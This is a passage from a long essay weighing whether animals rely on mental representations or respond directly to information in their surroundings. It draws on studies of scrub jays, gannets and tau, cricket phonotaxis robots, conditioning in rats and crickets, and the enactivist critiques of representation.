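# Do Animals Act on Mental Representations or Directly on the World, and How Could We Tell?

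## The question and the terms it is asked in

Animal cognition is the study of how animals perceive, learn, remember and decide. Most researchers explain behaviour by mental representations, which are inner states that stand for things in the world, such as where a bird left its food, how places in a home range are arranged, or perhaps what a rival has seen. A smaller group holds that animals need few or no such states. They think an animal acts well because it has become skilled at using information that its surroundings already supply. The dispute has lasted largely because both groups are explaining the same behaviour.

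Western scrub jays, birds of the crow family, bury food and come back for it later (caching), and they steal from one another (pilfering). If a jay that has itself stolen food buries worms while another jay looks on, it will often dig them up once it is alone and bury them somewhere new. It seldom moves worms that it buried in private.

One explanation is that the jay thinks the watcher saw the worms go in, knows where they are and will come for them. This is called mind-reading, or theory of mind. A second explanation is that the jay follows a rule about things it can observe, such as "food buried while another bird faces this way goes missing, so move it". The rule may be learned or inborn, and it does not refer to what the watcher sees, knows or wants. Researchers call this behaviour-reading.

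On the direct view, the animal does not consult a rule either. The philosopher van Woerkum-Rooker (2024), in *Ecologies of Animal Minds*, compares a raven re-hiding its food to a winger in football. Years of play have taught the winger where to look, and he moves into the space that opens without working out what the defenders believe or consulting rules about them. Similarly, a shaded spot a few metres away lets the raven hide its food for as long as the other bird's view is blocked, and the raven has learned through practice to notice such spots. Ecological psychologists call such an opportunity an affordance.

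All three explanations fit what an observer would see by watching one jay for an afternoon. They differ about what must happen inside the bird, and therefore about what it would do in situations nobody has tested yet.

### What counts as a representation

Martínez (2025) writes in *Mental Representation* that cognitive scientists postulate mental representations as entities inside a system that stand for, or are about, other things, often outside it. Under a stricter definition, a representation stands for something, guides what the animal does, can be active when that thing is absent, and can be wrong. A jay's memory of a cache would meet all four conditions. It is about worms at a certain spot, it guides the jay there while the worms are out of sight, and it is wrong if a thief has emptied the hole, in which case the jay digs and finds nothing.

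Many scientists use the word "representation" far more loosely. *Use and usability* (2026) sorts concepts of representation by how much they require. The weakest requires only that an inner state *r* carry information about some *x* in the world, meaning that *r* and *x* are statistically dependent and not by accident. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement, and so does any neural activity represent whatever it correlates with outside. If representation meant only this, the answer for animals would be yes without any experiment, and proponents of the direct view could agree. Van Woerkum-Rooker accepts that important processes go on in animals' nervous systems and denies only that they amount to inference.

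Even a thermostat raises the question of whether something represents the world or only responds to it. In older models, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and starts the boiler. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought the strip represents the temperature in a modest sense, because its designers gave it the job of indicating the temperature. Others see the strip only as a cause, arguing that its bending explains why the boiler starts and that saying it stands for the temperature predicts nothing further.

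The two camps also disagree about error. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the boiler stays off even in a cold room. Dretske's side can call this a misrepresentation of the room's temperature, while the other side replies that the strip has responded correctly to its own temperature, which the candle has raised. They have less to argue about when it comes to absent temperatures, since the strip has no state concerning any temperature that is not acting on it now.

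Error matters because it distinguishes representing a thing from merely being triggered by it. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) uses the example of a rope that triggers someone's representation of a snake. If a state represented whatever caused it, this one would represent snakes-or-ropes, the rope would fall under it, and nobody could ever be mistaken. Something other than the cause must therefore settle what the state is about. A common proposal is that its function does, so the state represents snakes because evolution or learning put it there to track them. The paper finds this proposal unsatisfactory too. On the functional account, a frog that snaps at a passing pellet has misrepresented it as a fly. But nothing in the snap suggests that the frog's state outlasts the fly, so even an animal that can be wrong may lack the mark of absence.

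For these reasons, the hard cases in animal research mostly involve things out of sight. Van Woerkum-Rooker defends the direct view in these cases too, arguing that a crow can remember where people leave sandwiches without storing any representation of the place, because remembering is a way of acting that routine and surroundings have shaped. Neuroscientists have not agreed on what "representation" means either. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), an attempt by philosophers and neuroscientists to settle the term, appeared in a leading review journal only in 2026.

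### What an association links

Associative learning is learning that links stimuli, actions and outcomes through repeated experience. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a bell much as they responded to the food that followed it. Edward Thorndike added that actions with pleasant outcomes tend to recur. Comparative psychologists usually treat learning of this kind as the simple explanation, which a "cognitive" explanation must improve on. Many learning theorists would say that an animal that merely associates may still have mental representations. David Hume had already explained reason in animals as association among ideas, so the things being linked were themselves mental.

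A rat that hears a tone before each delivery of food can learn to poke its nose into the food tray at the tone. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* distinguishes three things the tone may have become linked to: the nose poke, the general value of the reward, or a detailed memory of that particular food. Only the link from tone to nose poke is a plain reflex. A machine built wholly from such links would need no inner representation, as *Do rats learn conditional independence?* points out.

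Experimenters can tell these possibilities apart by training the rat, then pairing the food with a toxin, and then sounding the tone with no food present. The rat now responds less to the tone. A link between the tone and the movement would not explain this, because the toxin leaves that link unchanged. Nor would a link between the tone and general value, because the tone was never paired with the illness. Most likely, the tone activates an inner state that represents the food, which the rat now finds bad. This state is active while the food is absent, and it can be wrong, as it is whenever the tone sounds and no food comes.

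The same word can cover different kinds of learned response, as experiments on crickets show. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which crickets went without water for three days and then received four pairings of an odour with a drop of water, five minutes apart. The next day, after drinking their fill, they showed no preference for the odour, so the response depended on the current value of water to them. Other crickets received the same four pairings on each of three days, and these went to the odour even when they were full of water. Twelve pairings in a single day did not have this effect, so the spacing mattered as well as the number. A drug that blocks octopamine, a chemical messenger that appears to signal the value of water in the cricket's brain, abolished the response after the short training but not after the long training.

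An association can therefore start as a link to something the animal wants and later become a habit. The cricket result is weaker evidence of representation than the rat result, though, because thirst may simply let the odour drive the response, which would not require any state that is specifically about water.

The mathematics of associative learning has an expectation in it, or something that looks like one. Crickets, like rats, show blocking: once one cue reliably comes before water, a new cue presented alongside it gains little. The Rescorla–Wagner model accounts for this with the equation

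$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta\,(\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

Here ΔV is the change in a cue's associative strength on one trial, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates. When the cues already present have nearly all the strength the water can support, the bracketed term is near zero and a new cue gains almost no strength. Theorists call the bracketed term a prediction error, which makes ΣV a prediction that experience can contradict. A stricter reader may take ΣV as only a sum of connection strengths.

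Dretske's analysis treats associative learning as involving representation. Learning puts an inner indicator in control of movement because of what it indicates, and this makes the indicator a representation without the need for a designer. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, agreed that the analysis fits what physiologists know about conditioning, but thought that it misses necessary features of representation in humans. Either way, an experiment that rules out associative learning has often ruled out one kind of representation in favour of a richer kind, and need not bear on the direct view.

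### Two questions that come apart

Whether animals represent the world is a separate question from whether they represent other minds. A jay might have states that stand for worms under the sand and for a bird facing the tray, without having any state that stands for what that bird knows. But to attribute knowledge to the other bird, the jay needs a state that is about that knowledge, which is already a representation.

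This is why sceptics about mind-reading usually reject the direct view. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, the leading sceptic about ape mind-reading, has doubted for decades that chimpanzees think about mental states. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk nonetheless denied that sceptics must return to behaviourism's chains of stimulus and response. They proposed that a chimpanzee groups pursed lips and bristling hair under one abstract category, a threat display, predicts from it that charging or hitting will follow, and adjusts its own conduct. They wrote that "everyone agrees" that the chimpanzee's mind contains mental representations. Gibson's followers do not agree, but the remark shows that whether chimpanzees have representations is a separate question from whether they think about mental states. In a later essay Povinelli imagines a chimpanzee named Candy who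 is about to crush a mango with a coconut when she looks away to watch a squabble. She keeps her knowledge of coconuts and mangoes while she looks away, so Povinelli grants apes the mark of absence.

Gallagher and Povinelli compare the two routes in a 2012 paper. In behaviour-reading, the animal observes behaviour, sorts it into an abstract category and infers a prediction. Mind-reading adds an inference to a mental state before the prediction. Both routes involve inference, and both need inner states to carry it out. An experiment that fails to find mind-reading in jays therefore counts only against the extra step. It supports the direct view only if someone also shows that the jay can do without the category and the prediction.

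Shaun Gallagher, the philosopher of the pair, argues that it can. His position is a form of enactivism, the view that perceiving and thinking are activities of a whole organism and need few representations or none. An animal or an infant sees another's action as something to respond to, and Gallagher thinks this is already a practical understanding of the other. So someone can deny that animals represent minds without having to say that animals have no understanding of one another.

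Povinelli says in the same paper that his abstract categories are less like rules than like possibilities for action, weighed against likely reactions, and admits that his model strongly resembles Gallagher's. The remaining disagreement is about what an animal learns from experience. Behaviour-readers think it learns to abstract a category and apply it to new situations, while Van Woerkum-Rooker thinks it learns to attend to more of the situation it is in.

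### How the dispute arose

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals was "one of degree and not of kind", and he supported the claim with anecdotes about sulky horses and dreaming canaries. Later psychologists wanted better evidence, so Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes and recorded how they learned to get out. John Watson and then B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourists, tried to explain behaviour by stimuli and past consequences, without referring to inner states.

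Edward Tolman, a behaviourist himself, found this too narrow. Rats that had wandered through a maze without reward were later given food there, and they soon ran it as well as rats that had always been fed there, so they must have learned something before they were rewarded. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman proposed that a rat builds something like a map of its surroundings and uses it to choose a route. Computers later provided a respectable model for such proposals, since programs store and work on items that stand for other things. From the 1950s onward, psychologists studying humans returned to inner states, and animal researchers followed. The zoologist Donald Griffin argued for animal thinking and even consciousness in a series of books beginning in 1976.

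James Gibson dissented during this period. In 1955, he and Eleanor Gibson challenged the assumption that the senses deliver too little information and the mind must enrich it. He argued that an eye held still receives poor information, but a moving animal picks up information rich enough to guide it. The assumption had made mental representations seem necessary, and ecological psychology grew out of his objection to it.

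The question about other minds got its modern form in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* recounts that they showed one language-trained chimpanzee pictures of people struggling with problems, such as a shuttered door, and let her choose among other pictures, one of which might show a key. She did reasonably well, but she may only have associated keys with doors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), three philosophers who commented on the study, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, suggested testing whether the animal can predict what someone will do based on a false belief, and researchers have pursued this approach ever since. If the belief is true, the animal could predict the action just as well from the state of the world,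 so researchers can't tell whether it is using the belief or the world.

Thirty years later, opinion was still split. *Crossing the Rubicon* describes one camp that thought Darwin was wrong to see no break between human and animal minds, and another that concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge but not their beliefs.

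## The case that animals deal with the world directly

The direct view began as a theory of vision, with Gibson's objection to studying vision with the eye held still. The image on a still eye's retina is ambiguous because a small nearby rock and a large distant one can fill the same patch of it. An animal with only that image would have to work out which rock it faced. Gibson's followers call this supposed extra work enrichment and deny that animals need it.

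Ecological psychologists start from a moving animal. Light reflects off the ground, the trees and the water, and fills the air with a pattern that depends on how those surfaces lie, which Gibson called the ambient optic array. As the animal moves, the pattern changes in lawful ways. Things ahead expand, things behind shrink, and nearby things slide past faster than distant ones, so one step to the side is enough to tell a near rock from a distant one. Sound and odour also have structure, since a smell grows or fades as the animal walks. On this account, perceiving takes time and involves the whole animal, including the head that turns the eyes and the body that walks or flies. Learning to perceive means getting better at telling useful patterns from useless ones. Van Woerkum-Rooker gives the example of a young bird that bends twigs in its beak and gradually learns which ones are springy enough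 for a nest.

In Gibson's theory, an animal first perceives what it can do. For example, it perceives that it can cross a gap before it perceives that the gap is a metre wide. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for such opportunities and defined the affordances of the environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". An affordance depends on the animal as much as on the place. Rats are bigger than hamsters, but both treat a lever as reachable at the same ratio of lever height to their own reach when they rear up. An animal sensitive to this ratio doesn't need to know the lever's height in centimetres.

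### Time to contact

The theory would be hard to assess if nobody could name a pattern in the light that does the work of a calculation. The psychologist David Lee named one in the 1970s. Suppose an animal approaches a surface of width *S* at speed *v*, and the surface is a distance *Z* away. As long as the surface looks fairly small, its visual angle θ is about *S/Z*, and this angle grows at a rate of about *Sv/Z*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

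$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot{\theta}} = \frac{S/Z}{Sv/Z^{2}} = \frac{Z}{v}$$

The width cancels out, leaving distance divided by speed, which is the time until contact if the speed stays the same. Lee called this quantity tau. For example, a patch of weed one metre wide, seen from 20 metres by a bird approaching at 10 metres per second, spans an angle of 0.05 radians that grows by 0.025 radians per second, so tau is two seconds. If the patch is twice as wide, the angle and its growth rate both double, and tau is still two seconds. The bird does not need to estimate the patch's size or distance, or its own speed.

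Gannets are seabirds that plunge after fish from as high as 30 metres. They steer with their wings on the way down and must fold them back just before they hit the water. In 1981 Lee and Reddish proposed that a gannet starts to fold its wings when tau falls to a fixed value.

But a diving gannet speeds up, and tau does not include acceleration. At 20 metres and 10 metres per second tau is two seconds, but a bird accelerating under gravity covers the 20 metres in about 1.24 seconds. This error makes the proposal testable. A gannet that knew the true time remaining could fold its wings with the same time left on every dive, whereas one that relies on tau should have less time left on short dives. If it folds when tau reaches 0.8 seconds, say, it will have about 0.52 seconds left on a dive from 5 metres and about 0.65 seconds on a dive from 20 metres. The error shrinks as the bird nears the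 water, where timing matters most. *Landing maneuvers of houseflies on vertical and inverted surfaces* summarises this work and reports that gannets do start to streamline when tau drops below a threshold. In the paper's own experiments, houseflies began to brake at a fixed tau whether they were landing on a wall or a ceiling.

Whether the gannet's two seconds is a mistake is the same dispute as the one about the thermostat and the candle. If some state in the bird has the job of standing for the time remaining, that state is wrong by three quarters of a second. If its job is only to make the bird fold its wings at a workable moment, nothing has gone wrong. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the gannet represents anything. It does show that a well-timed dive is no evidence that the bird has estimated distance or speed, though many people would have assumed it had to.

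In *Visual control of velocity of approach by pigeons when landing*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (1993) tested tau more closely by comparing it with constant braking. If a bird brakes evenly and stops exactly at its perch, tau falls by half a second every second. If the bird keeps tau falling at a steady rate between 0.5 and 1, it must brake harder and harder and will still touch the perch with a little speed left. Lee and colleagues analysed film of 46 landings, some by birds with one eye covered. In all conditions tau fell in almost a straight line, at a rate of about 0.8. Constant braking would have made speed fall in a straight line, but a straight line fitted tau much better than speed. The birds also began to extend their feet at a tau of about 150 milliseconds. Two of the researchers had earlier analysed the same flights using the position of the eye and concluded that pigeons with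 normal vision go by distance. Pigeons bob their heads as they land, so the answer depended partly on which point of the bird the researchers measured.

Most of the problems for tau came from studies of people. Tresilian (1995), in *Perceptual and cognitive processes in time-to-contact estimation*, discusses an experiment in which Lacquaniti and Maioli dropped balls into people's hands from heights of up to 1.2 metres. If people tensed their muscles at a fixed tau, they should have tensed closer to contact for lower drops, for the same reason that a gannet should leave less time before hitting the water in a shorter dive. Instead, most of the muscles tensed about 100 milliseconds before the ball arrived, whatever the height. Tresilian replied that this refutes a fixed threshold but not the use of tau. He also suggested, however, that people may have learned how long a short fall takes and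 judged it from the distance, even though tau was supposed to make judging distance unnecessary. In his revised hypothesis, the nervous system combines several sources of timing information, from more than one sense, and still passes the result to the muscles by a fast route that bypasses thought. *Visually timed action* (1999) called the original hypothesis false and treated tau as one source among many, with the task and the situation determining which ones matter.

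So tau has survived as one of the sources of information animals use, but not as the only one. I expect this to trouble a Gibsonian only partly, since the other sources are also in the light. But a nervous system that weighs several imperfect sources against each other looks more like it is making an estimate than one that picks up a single decisive pattern. *Comparison of Visually Guided Flight in Insects and Birds* notes that pigeons have brain cells with the response properties needed to calculate time to contact. A defender of the direct view can answer that these cells respond to a perch that is in plain view throughout, so the pigeon doesn't need a representation of it.

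### A cricket with four neurons

A female cricket who hears males singing seems to need to recognise the song of her own species, locate it, choose between rivals and get there. The roboticist Barbara Webb built a robot that locates the song without first recognising it, although one would expect a cricket's brain to do both in that order.

The robot copies the physics of the cricket's ears, which are on its legs and joined by an air tube. Sound reaches each eardrum from both inside and outside, and the two waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on where the sound comes from. This gives a very small animal a good sense of direction, but only for sounds of about the right wavelength, so the cricket locates sounds at the pitch of a male's song better than sounds at other pitches. The robot has two microphones 18 millimetres apart and an electronic delay in place of the tube. Webb (2001),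 in *View From the Boundary*, reports that the robot preferred a song at the right pitch to one at the wrong pitch, although it had no other filter for pitch.

Four simulated neurons steer the robot. Two of them receive the sound, one on each side, and each excites a neuron that turns the robot to its own side. A louder sound makes a neuron fire sooner, and whichever side fires first blocks the other. The connections also weaken quickly with use and need a gap to recover, so a continuous sound soon has no effect, while in a slow song the pulses come too far apart to add up to a turn. In *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, Webb and Harrison played the robot pulses at intervals from 18 to 82 milliseconds. It tracked those between 26 and 58 milliseconds, which is close to what real crickets prefer, although no part of the robot is dedicated to recognising a song.

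The robot also reproduced behaviour that researchers had taken as evidence of a separate recogniser. When a song came from directly overhead, the robot wandered about as if tracking something, as crickets do. When Webb added a continuous tone from one side, the robot turned and headed directly away from the tone, where the song's pattern was clearer. Between two identical songs, it went to one without dithering. The robot had neurons whose firing rate matched how attractive a song was, but this rate was a by-product that played no part in the steering. Real crickets have neurons like this too, and their firing rates alone therefore do not show that they recognise the song.

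This shows that a simple mechanism would be enough, but not that crickets use it. Webb and Harrison point out that a cricket has about 100,000 times more neurons than the robot, though it also has six jointed legs to control and much else to do. Later recordings went against the robot on one point, because crickets do seem to have a recogniser. *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* reports strong support for a circuit in the cricket's brain that splits the response to each sound pulse in two and delays one copy by the interval typical of the species, so that a detector responds strongly when the delayed copy coincides with the next pulse. *Response properties of spiking and non-spiking brain neurons mirror pulse interval selectivity* describes the recogniser's link to steering as still poorly understood. The steering may be about as simple as Webb thought, because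 walking crickets turn towards single pulses within 55 to 60 milliseconds, before the brain has had time to assess a whole chirp. A detector that responds to a song while it is playing is also very different from a state that stands for something absent.

### Whether covariation is enough

Webb knew that many biologists would still say the robot's neurons represent the song. She thought they often meant only that the neurons' activity correlates with the song, a weak sense in which the current in a wire also represents the position of a switch. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, developed a similar point into a general argument.

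Rolla argues in *Do babies represent?* that patterns of brain activity do not have content merely because they covary with things outside the brain. To have content, in the philosophical sense, is to represent things as being a certain way, truly or falsely. The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, so a forester can use the rings to work out how old the tree is, but the rings do not represent its age truly or falsely. Someone who believes in mental representations must therefore either explain where content comes from, using only ordinary natural facts, or accept that some cognition has none. Rolla thinks that nobody has properly explained this, which leaves the second option.

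The first part of this argument is hard to reject, and the philosophers who explain content by biological function already accept it. They answer that a frog's snap at a fly, unlike a tree's rings, has a function and can misfire. Hutto and Myin agree that the frog is directed at the fly but deny that this amounts to saying anything about it. The main question seems to me to be whether there is anything more to explain than directedness that can go wrong, and experiments on frogs couldn't settle it. The second part of the argument is weaker because it relies on the lack of a finished explanation of content. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, count many proposals and no consensus. That is a poor record, but it doesn't prove that content can't be explained.

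They also ask what enactivists would replace representations with, and what brains contribute if they do not represent. This question is most pressing for things that are out of sight. Hutto and Myin accept that adult humans have thoughts with content, which they explain by public symbols, especially language. On their account, people can think about last summer because they grew up with words and pictures. Even if this is right about people, it does not explain how jays deal with things out of sight, because jays have no language.

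Babies who cannot yet talk are a test case for the same reason. Baillargeon and DeVos got infants of three and a half months used to toy carrots, one short and one tall, sliding behind a screen and out the other side. Then they cut a window in the top half of the screen. The tall carrot should have appeared in the window as it passed, but a trick kept it hidden. The infants looked longer at this than at a short carrot passing below the window, and many psychologists concluded that they represented the hidden carrot. Rolla objects that this conclusion assumes that whatever explains a reaction to a contrived event also explains ordinary perception, and proposes that the babies were surprised because a bodily habit of anticipation went unfulfilled. That could be right, but the babies' anticipation was specific to the height of a carrot they could not see at that moment, which leaves the question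 of what in the baby kept track of the height.

### Barton and Barrett's four premises

The most direct recent attack on representations in animal research is *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), by the evolutionary anthropologist Robert Barton and the psychologist Louise Barrett. Their complaint is as much about the state of their field as about philosophy.

One argument that animals deal with the world directly starts from the lack of agreed criteria for showing that an animal has a representation. Experiments on jays and rats give results that are consistent with a memory of past events but do not rule out other explanations. Researchers hedge with terms such as "episodic-like memory", and the standard of proof keeps shifting. Barton and Barrett suggest that the question may be insoluble as it stands. This is a fair description of the literature, but it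 counts against representations only if the alternative does better, and ecological psychologists have no agreed test for when an animal has perceived an affordance. Researchers can also stipulate criteria. The stricter definition of a representation, which requires that it can stand for something absent and can be wrong, is one attempt to do so.

They next argue that representations lead to a regress. If a representation is something like an inner picture or map, then something inside the animal has to look at it and decide what to do. That inner reader would need representations of its own, and another reader to consult them. Writers on the subject describe this as homunculi (little men) inside homunculi. The regress defeats any theory that needs a reader, but it is less of a problem for a theory on which an internal state guides behaviour simply through its effects. For example, a rat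 may learn to expect a food in a tray and later be made ill by that food. Its expectation then leads it to stay away from the tray, without anything inside the rat having to read the expectation.

Barton and Barrett then argue that the brain has no boundary between perceiving and thinking. On the usual view, the senses deliver input to a central region that does the cognitive work and sends commands to the muscles. In primates, however, visual connections spread through most of the cortex, well beyond the areas at the back that textbooks call visual. The first visual area of a macaque's cortex is 51 per cent of the size of the human one, while its later visual areas are only 14 per cent of the size of ours. These later areas, which differ most in size, are also involved in attention, working memory and handling numbers. Barton and Barrett ask which of these functions is vision and which is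 cognition, and suspect that the question makes no sense. This seems to be good evidence against a separate thinking compartment, but someone who believes in representations could accept all of it and place the representations in the visual cortex.

Their last premise is that researchers took planning, executive control and theory of mind from human psychology and then looked for them in other species. People ask whether crows are "feathered apes", and Barton and Barrett remark that nobody asks whether humans are wingless crows. They think this habit leads researchers to control for bodies as a nuisance, when bodies are part of the explanation. In one study, three species of monkey watched an experimenter's sleight of hand, and their responses depended on whether they had opposable thumbs. In other studies, babies watch a toy go into a new hiding place and reach for the old one. Babies who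 fail this test can pass it if an experimenter puts weights on their arms at the right moment or stands them up. Barton and Barrett reason that this shouldn't matter if the test measures a stable inner concept of an object. But a baby may know where the toy is, and the weights may merely disrupt a habit of reaching, in which case the test was a bad measure of a real concept.

The premises make a strong case against one theory, in which a detached central processor manipulates inner pictures and could run equally well in a crow or an octopus. They don't count against the more modest claim that some states in animals stand for absent things. Barton and Barrett discuss absent things only in a note, where they grant that these raise important questions but deny that representation is the only answer. They also accept that people can think without moving, and hold that such thinking reuses the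 systems that guide action.

### Reaching what is out of sight

Gibson's own account of hidden things began with how they disappear. When one sheet of paper slides behind another, the hidden sheet loses its visible surface steadily along one edge while the front sheet stays whole. When it slides back, the surface returns along the same edge. Things that are destroyed, for instance by burning, do not vanish this way. Gibson called the boundary an occluding edge and argued that an animal that has seen something go behind one has perceived that it still exists, without needing a mental image of it. This seems a good account of the moment of disappearance, but it helps less in explaining behavior an hour later, after the flow of light that contained the information has ended.

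Van Woerkum-Rooker tries to close this gap with the idea of nested affordances, which philosophers such as Jelle Bruineberg, Anthony Chemero and Erik Rietveld developed for humans. In one of their examples, a person wants a banana when none is in sight. The person cannot see a future purchase, because no light from it reaches their eyes. But the front door affords leaving the house, the street affords walking to the shop, and the shop reliably has bananas because people keep buying them and the staff keep restocking. Each opportunity is part of a larger one, and someone who knows the neighbourhood can respond to the larger one directly.

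The information here is weaker than Gibson's. The laws of optics tie the expansion of an approaching surface to its approach, whereas the shop may have run out. Van Woerkum-Rooker accepts this and says that reliable information is good enough. A rustle in the forest does not always mean a predator, but a deer still benefits from treating it as a sign of one. Nest-building has the same structure. What a bird can do with a twig depends on how much of the nest is built, and each twig it adds limits which ones will fit next, so the bird can build a nest without starting from a picture of one. Van Woerkum-Rooker also applies the idea to long-distance navigation, jays' memory of buried food and ravens' dealings with their rivals.

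The nest is the stronger of the two examples, because the bird can see the half-built nest and so has less to remember. In the banana case, two people can stand at the same front door in the same light, and only the one who has been to the shop before will set off in the right direction. The difference must be in the people. Van Woerkum-Rooker would call it a difference in skill or attunement, and most psychologists would call it a memory of where the shop is. Unless defenders of the first description can say how a skilled animal without a stored location would behave differently from an animal with one, the two descriptions differ only in wording.

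### Whether any result could count against it

The most common complaint about the direct view is that "information in the environment" can stretch to fit anything. A defender can say that an animal succeeded because it was attuned to the information, or failed because the information was missing. Van Woerkum-Rooker explains failure this way at one point, suggesting that an animal that fails a test of whether it knows that hidden objects persist may not lack any ability, because the experimental set-up may not have supplied the pattern that specifies "retrievable" for an animal with that body. Any particular failure might have this explanation, but if the theory can always use it, no failure can count as evidence against the theory.

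Supporters of the direct view reply that it tells researchers where to look. Researchers usually prefer an associative explanation to a cognitive one, following a rule known as Morgan's canon. Van Woerkum-Rooker proposes that they instead systematically vary the opportunities the surroundings offer and see how the behaviour changes. Someone convinced that a cue must exist will search for it, and Webb's robot came out of such a search. Researchers who treat smell or the position of the sun as a nuisance to eliminate may never find out that the animal was using it.

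I think the reply works where the information is specified before the experiment starts. The best case is tau, because Lee's formula for it predicted when a bird or a person should act, and some of those predictions failed. Nested affordances have no formula yet, and their defenders have mostly used them to redescribe existing results. Believers in representation are not much better off when they add a new inner state for each new result. Schlicht and Starzak warn against this and demand that claims about representation be falsifiable. The equivalent demand on the direct view would be to list in advance the cues that could guide an animal towards something hidden, then remove them and see whether the animal still goes to the right place, which would be a problem for the view.

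## The case that animals represent the world

People who credit animals with representations can concede that the gannet's dive and the cricket robot's four neurons don't require them. But they object that such cases are a biased sample, because the water or the song acts on the animal or robot the whole time. They point out that animals deal with absent things, make mistakes, often behave in ways that fit arithmetic on distances and times, and see an object as the same size while its image on the eye changes. Each of these facts supports an independent argument, and some prominent defenders of representation accept one argument and reject another.

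### Dealing with what is absent

By the early 1990s, engineers had built insect-like robots that moved about competently with no inner model of their surroundings, and some philosophers concluded that minds in general could do without representations. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, accepted that the robots worked this way but rejected the conclusion. They pointed out that in every task the robots had mastered, the surroundings supplied a signal that could steer the robot.

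Clark and Toribio called a task "representation-hungry" if its target gives off no consistent physical signal that could guide behavior directly. The target may be absent, as when someone buys beans today for tomorrow's coffee. Or it may be abstract, meaning here that its instances produce signals with nothing physical in common, as the pope's belongings do. No feature of the light reflected from a ring and a robe marks both as the pope's, so a system that responds to both as his seems to need one inner state that covers them.

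Clark and Toribio use macaques as their animal example. Monkeys that groom a high-ranking female tend to get her support in fights. Other macaques often avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. They are responding to a past event, so it looks as if they must have kept something that stands for it. Clark and Toribio allowed that somebody might one day explain such behaviour without representations, but said that nobody had yet done so.

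Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, objects that there can be plenty of information about an absent target. A tourist who lands at an airport 60 kilometres from Milan's cathedral gets no signal from the cathedral and has no mental map of the city, but she can get there using signs, metro maps and directions from passers-by. Many wasps similarly mark the places they have visited with a chemical, so they don't have to remember them. Robots with no memory store have learned to solve T-shaped mazes by storing the information they needed in their position relative to the walls. Monkeys that groom each other also tend to sit, feed and sleep near each other, and their displays of dominance can be plain enough for an untrained human to read, so a macaque that often sees a rival beside a powerful female may not need to remember seeing them groom each other.

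This criticism of the macaque example is fair, since watching a troop does not separate what a monkey remembers from what it can still see. But Facchin says he is not arguing that animals lack representations, only that their surroundings usually contain the information they need. His argument therefore does not apply where an experimenter has removed that information. If someone wiped off a wasp's chemical mark, a wasp that relied on the mark should search the same place again, whereas a wasp that remembered searching there should not. Facchin also counts explanations by association as non-representational, which is doubtful for the rat that responds less to a tone after the food it signals has made the rat ill.

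In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin argue, more radically, that behaviour towards absent things needs representations only if behaviour towards present things does. Suppose someone has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years. One day somebody removes it, but she still walks the same curve, perhaps because the lights are off and she has not noticed. If she had no representation of the sideboard while it was there, removing it cannot have given her one. Degenaar and Myin treat mental imagery in the same way, as a partial re-enactment of looking. People who picture an object make some of the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it.

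The sideboard example does show that an object's absence is not enough to show that an animal is using a representation, because a habit can outlast the thing that shaped it. But the example fits the macaque less well. The woman practised her curve around a real sideboard thousands of times, while the monkey may be avoiding this rival for the first time, because of something it saw once. It is not repeating anything it did during the grooming. Seeing the grooming changed something in the monkey that affects its behaviour now. Degenaar and Myin could call this a changed readiness to respond, but they would then have to explain why a readiness specific to one past event does not represent that event.

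### Searching in the wrong place

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple instead. The dog does not see this and stands barking up the oak. Most people would say that the dog mistakenly thinks the cat is in the oak. According to the argument from error, a mistake requires something that can be right or wrong. Neither the oak nor the barking is right or wrong about where the cat is, so some state in the dog must be. The same reasoning applies to desert ants. When an experimenter picks up an ant on its way home and puts it down elsewhere, it walks to where its nest would be if the ant had not been moved.

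A tree's rings are not right or wrong about its age. Similarly, Adams and Maher say in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that when a palaeontologist misreads a fossil bone, the mistake is hers, not the fossil's. A dog that barks up the wrong tree seems to be different, because it is mistaken whether or not anybody interprets its behaviour.

A defender of the direct view can answer by returning to the sideboard. The woman who still walks around the spot where it stood need not believe anything false. Her habit no longer fits the hallway, as an observer who knows about the removal can see. On this view, the dog barks as it usually does at the end of a chase, but the cat has not done what it usually does. An observer who calls the barking an error is comparing it with facts that only the observer knows.

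Some philosophers who accept that humans have mental representations also resist the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* sets out Donald Davidson's reasons for denying that animals without language have beliefs. Believing that the cat is in the tree is different from believing that the small furry object is in the tallest object in the yard, and Davidson thought that nothing a dog does could show which of these it believes. He also held that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief, which requires language. David Armstrong replied to the first point that people who talk about a dog's beliefs normally mean only to pick out the cat and the tree, and leave open how the dog thinks of them. Even if Davidson was right about belief, the argument from error can survive in a weaker form, because an animal's inner value for the distance to its nest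 can be too large without being a belief.

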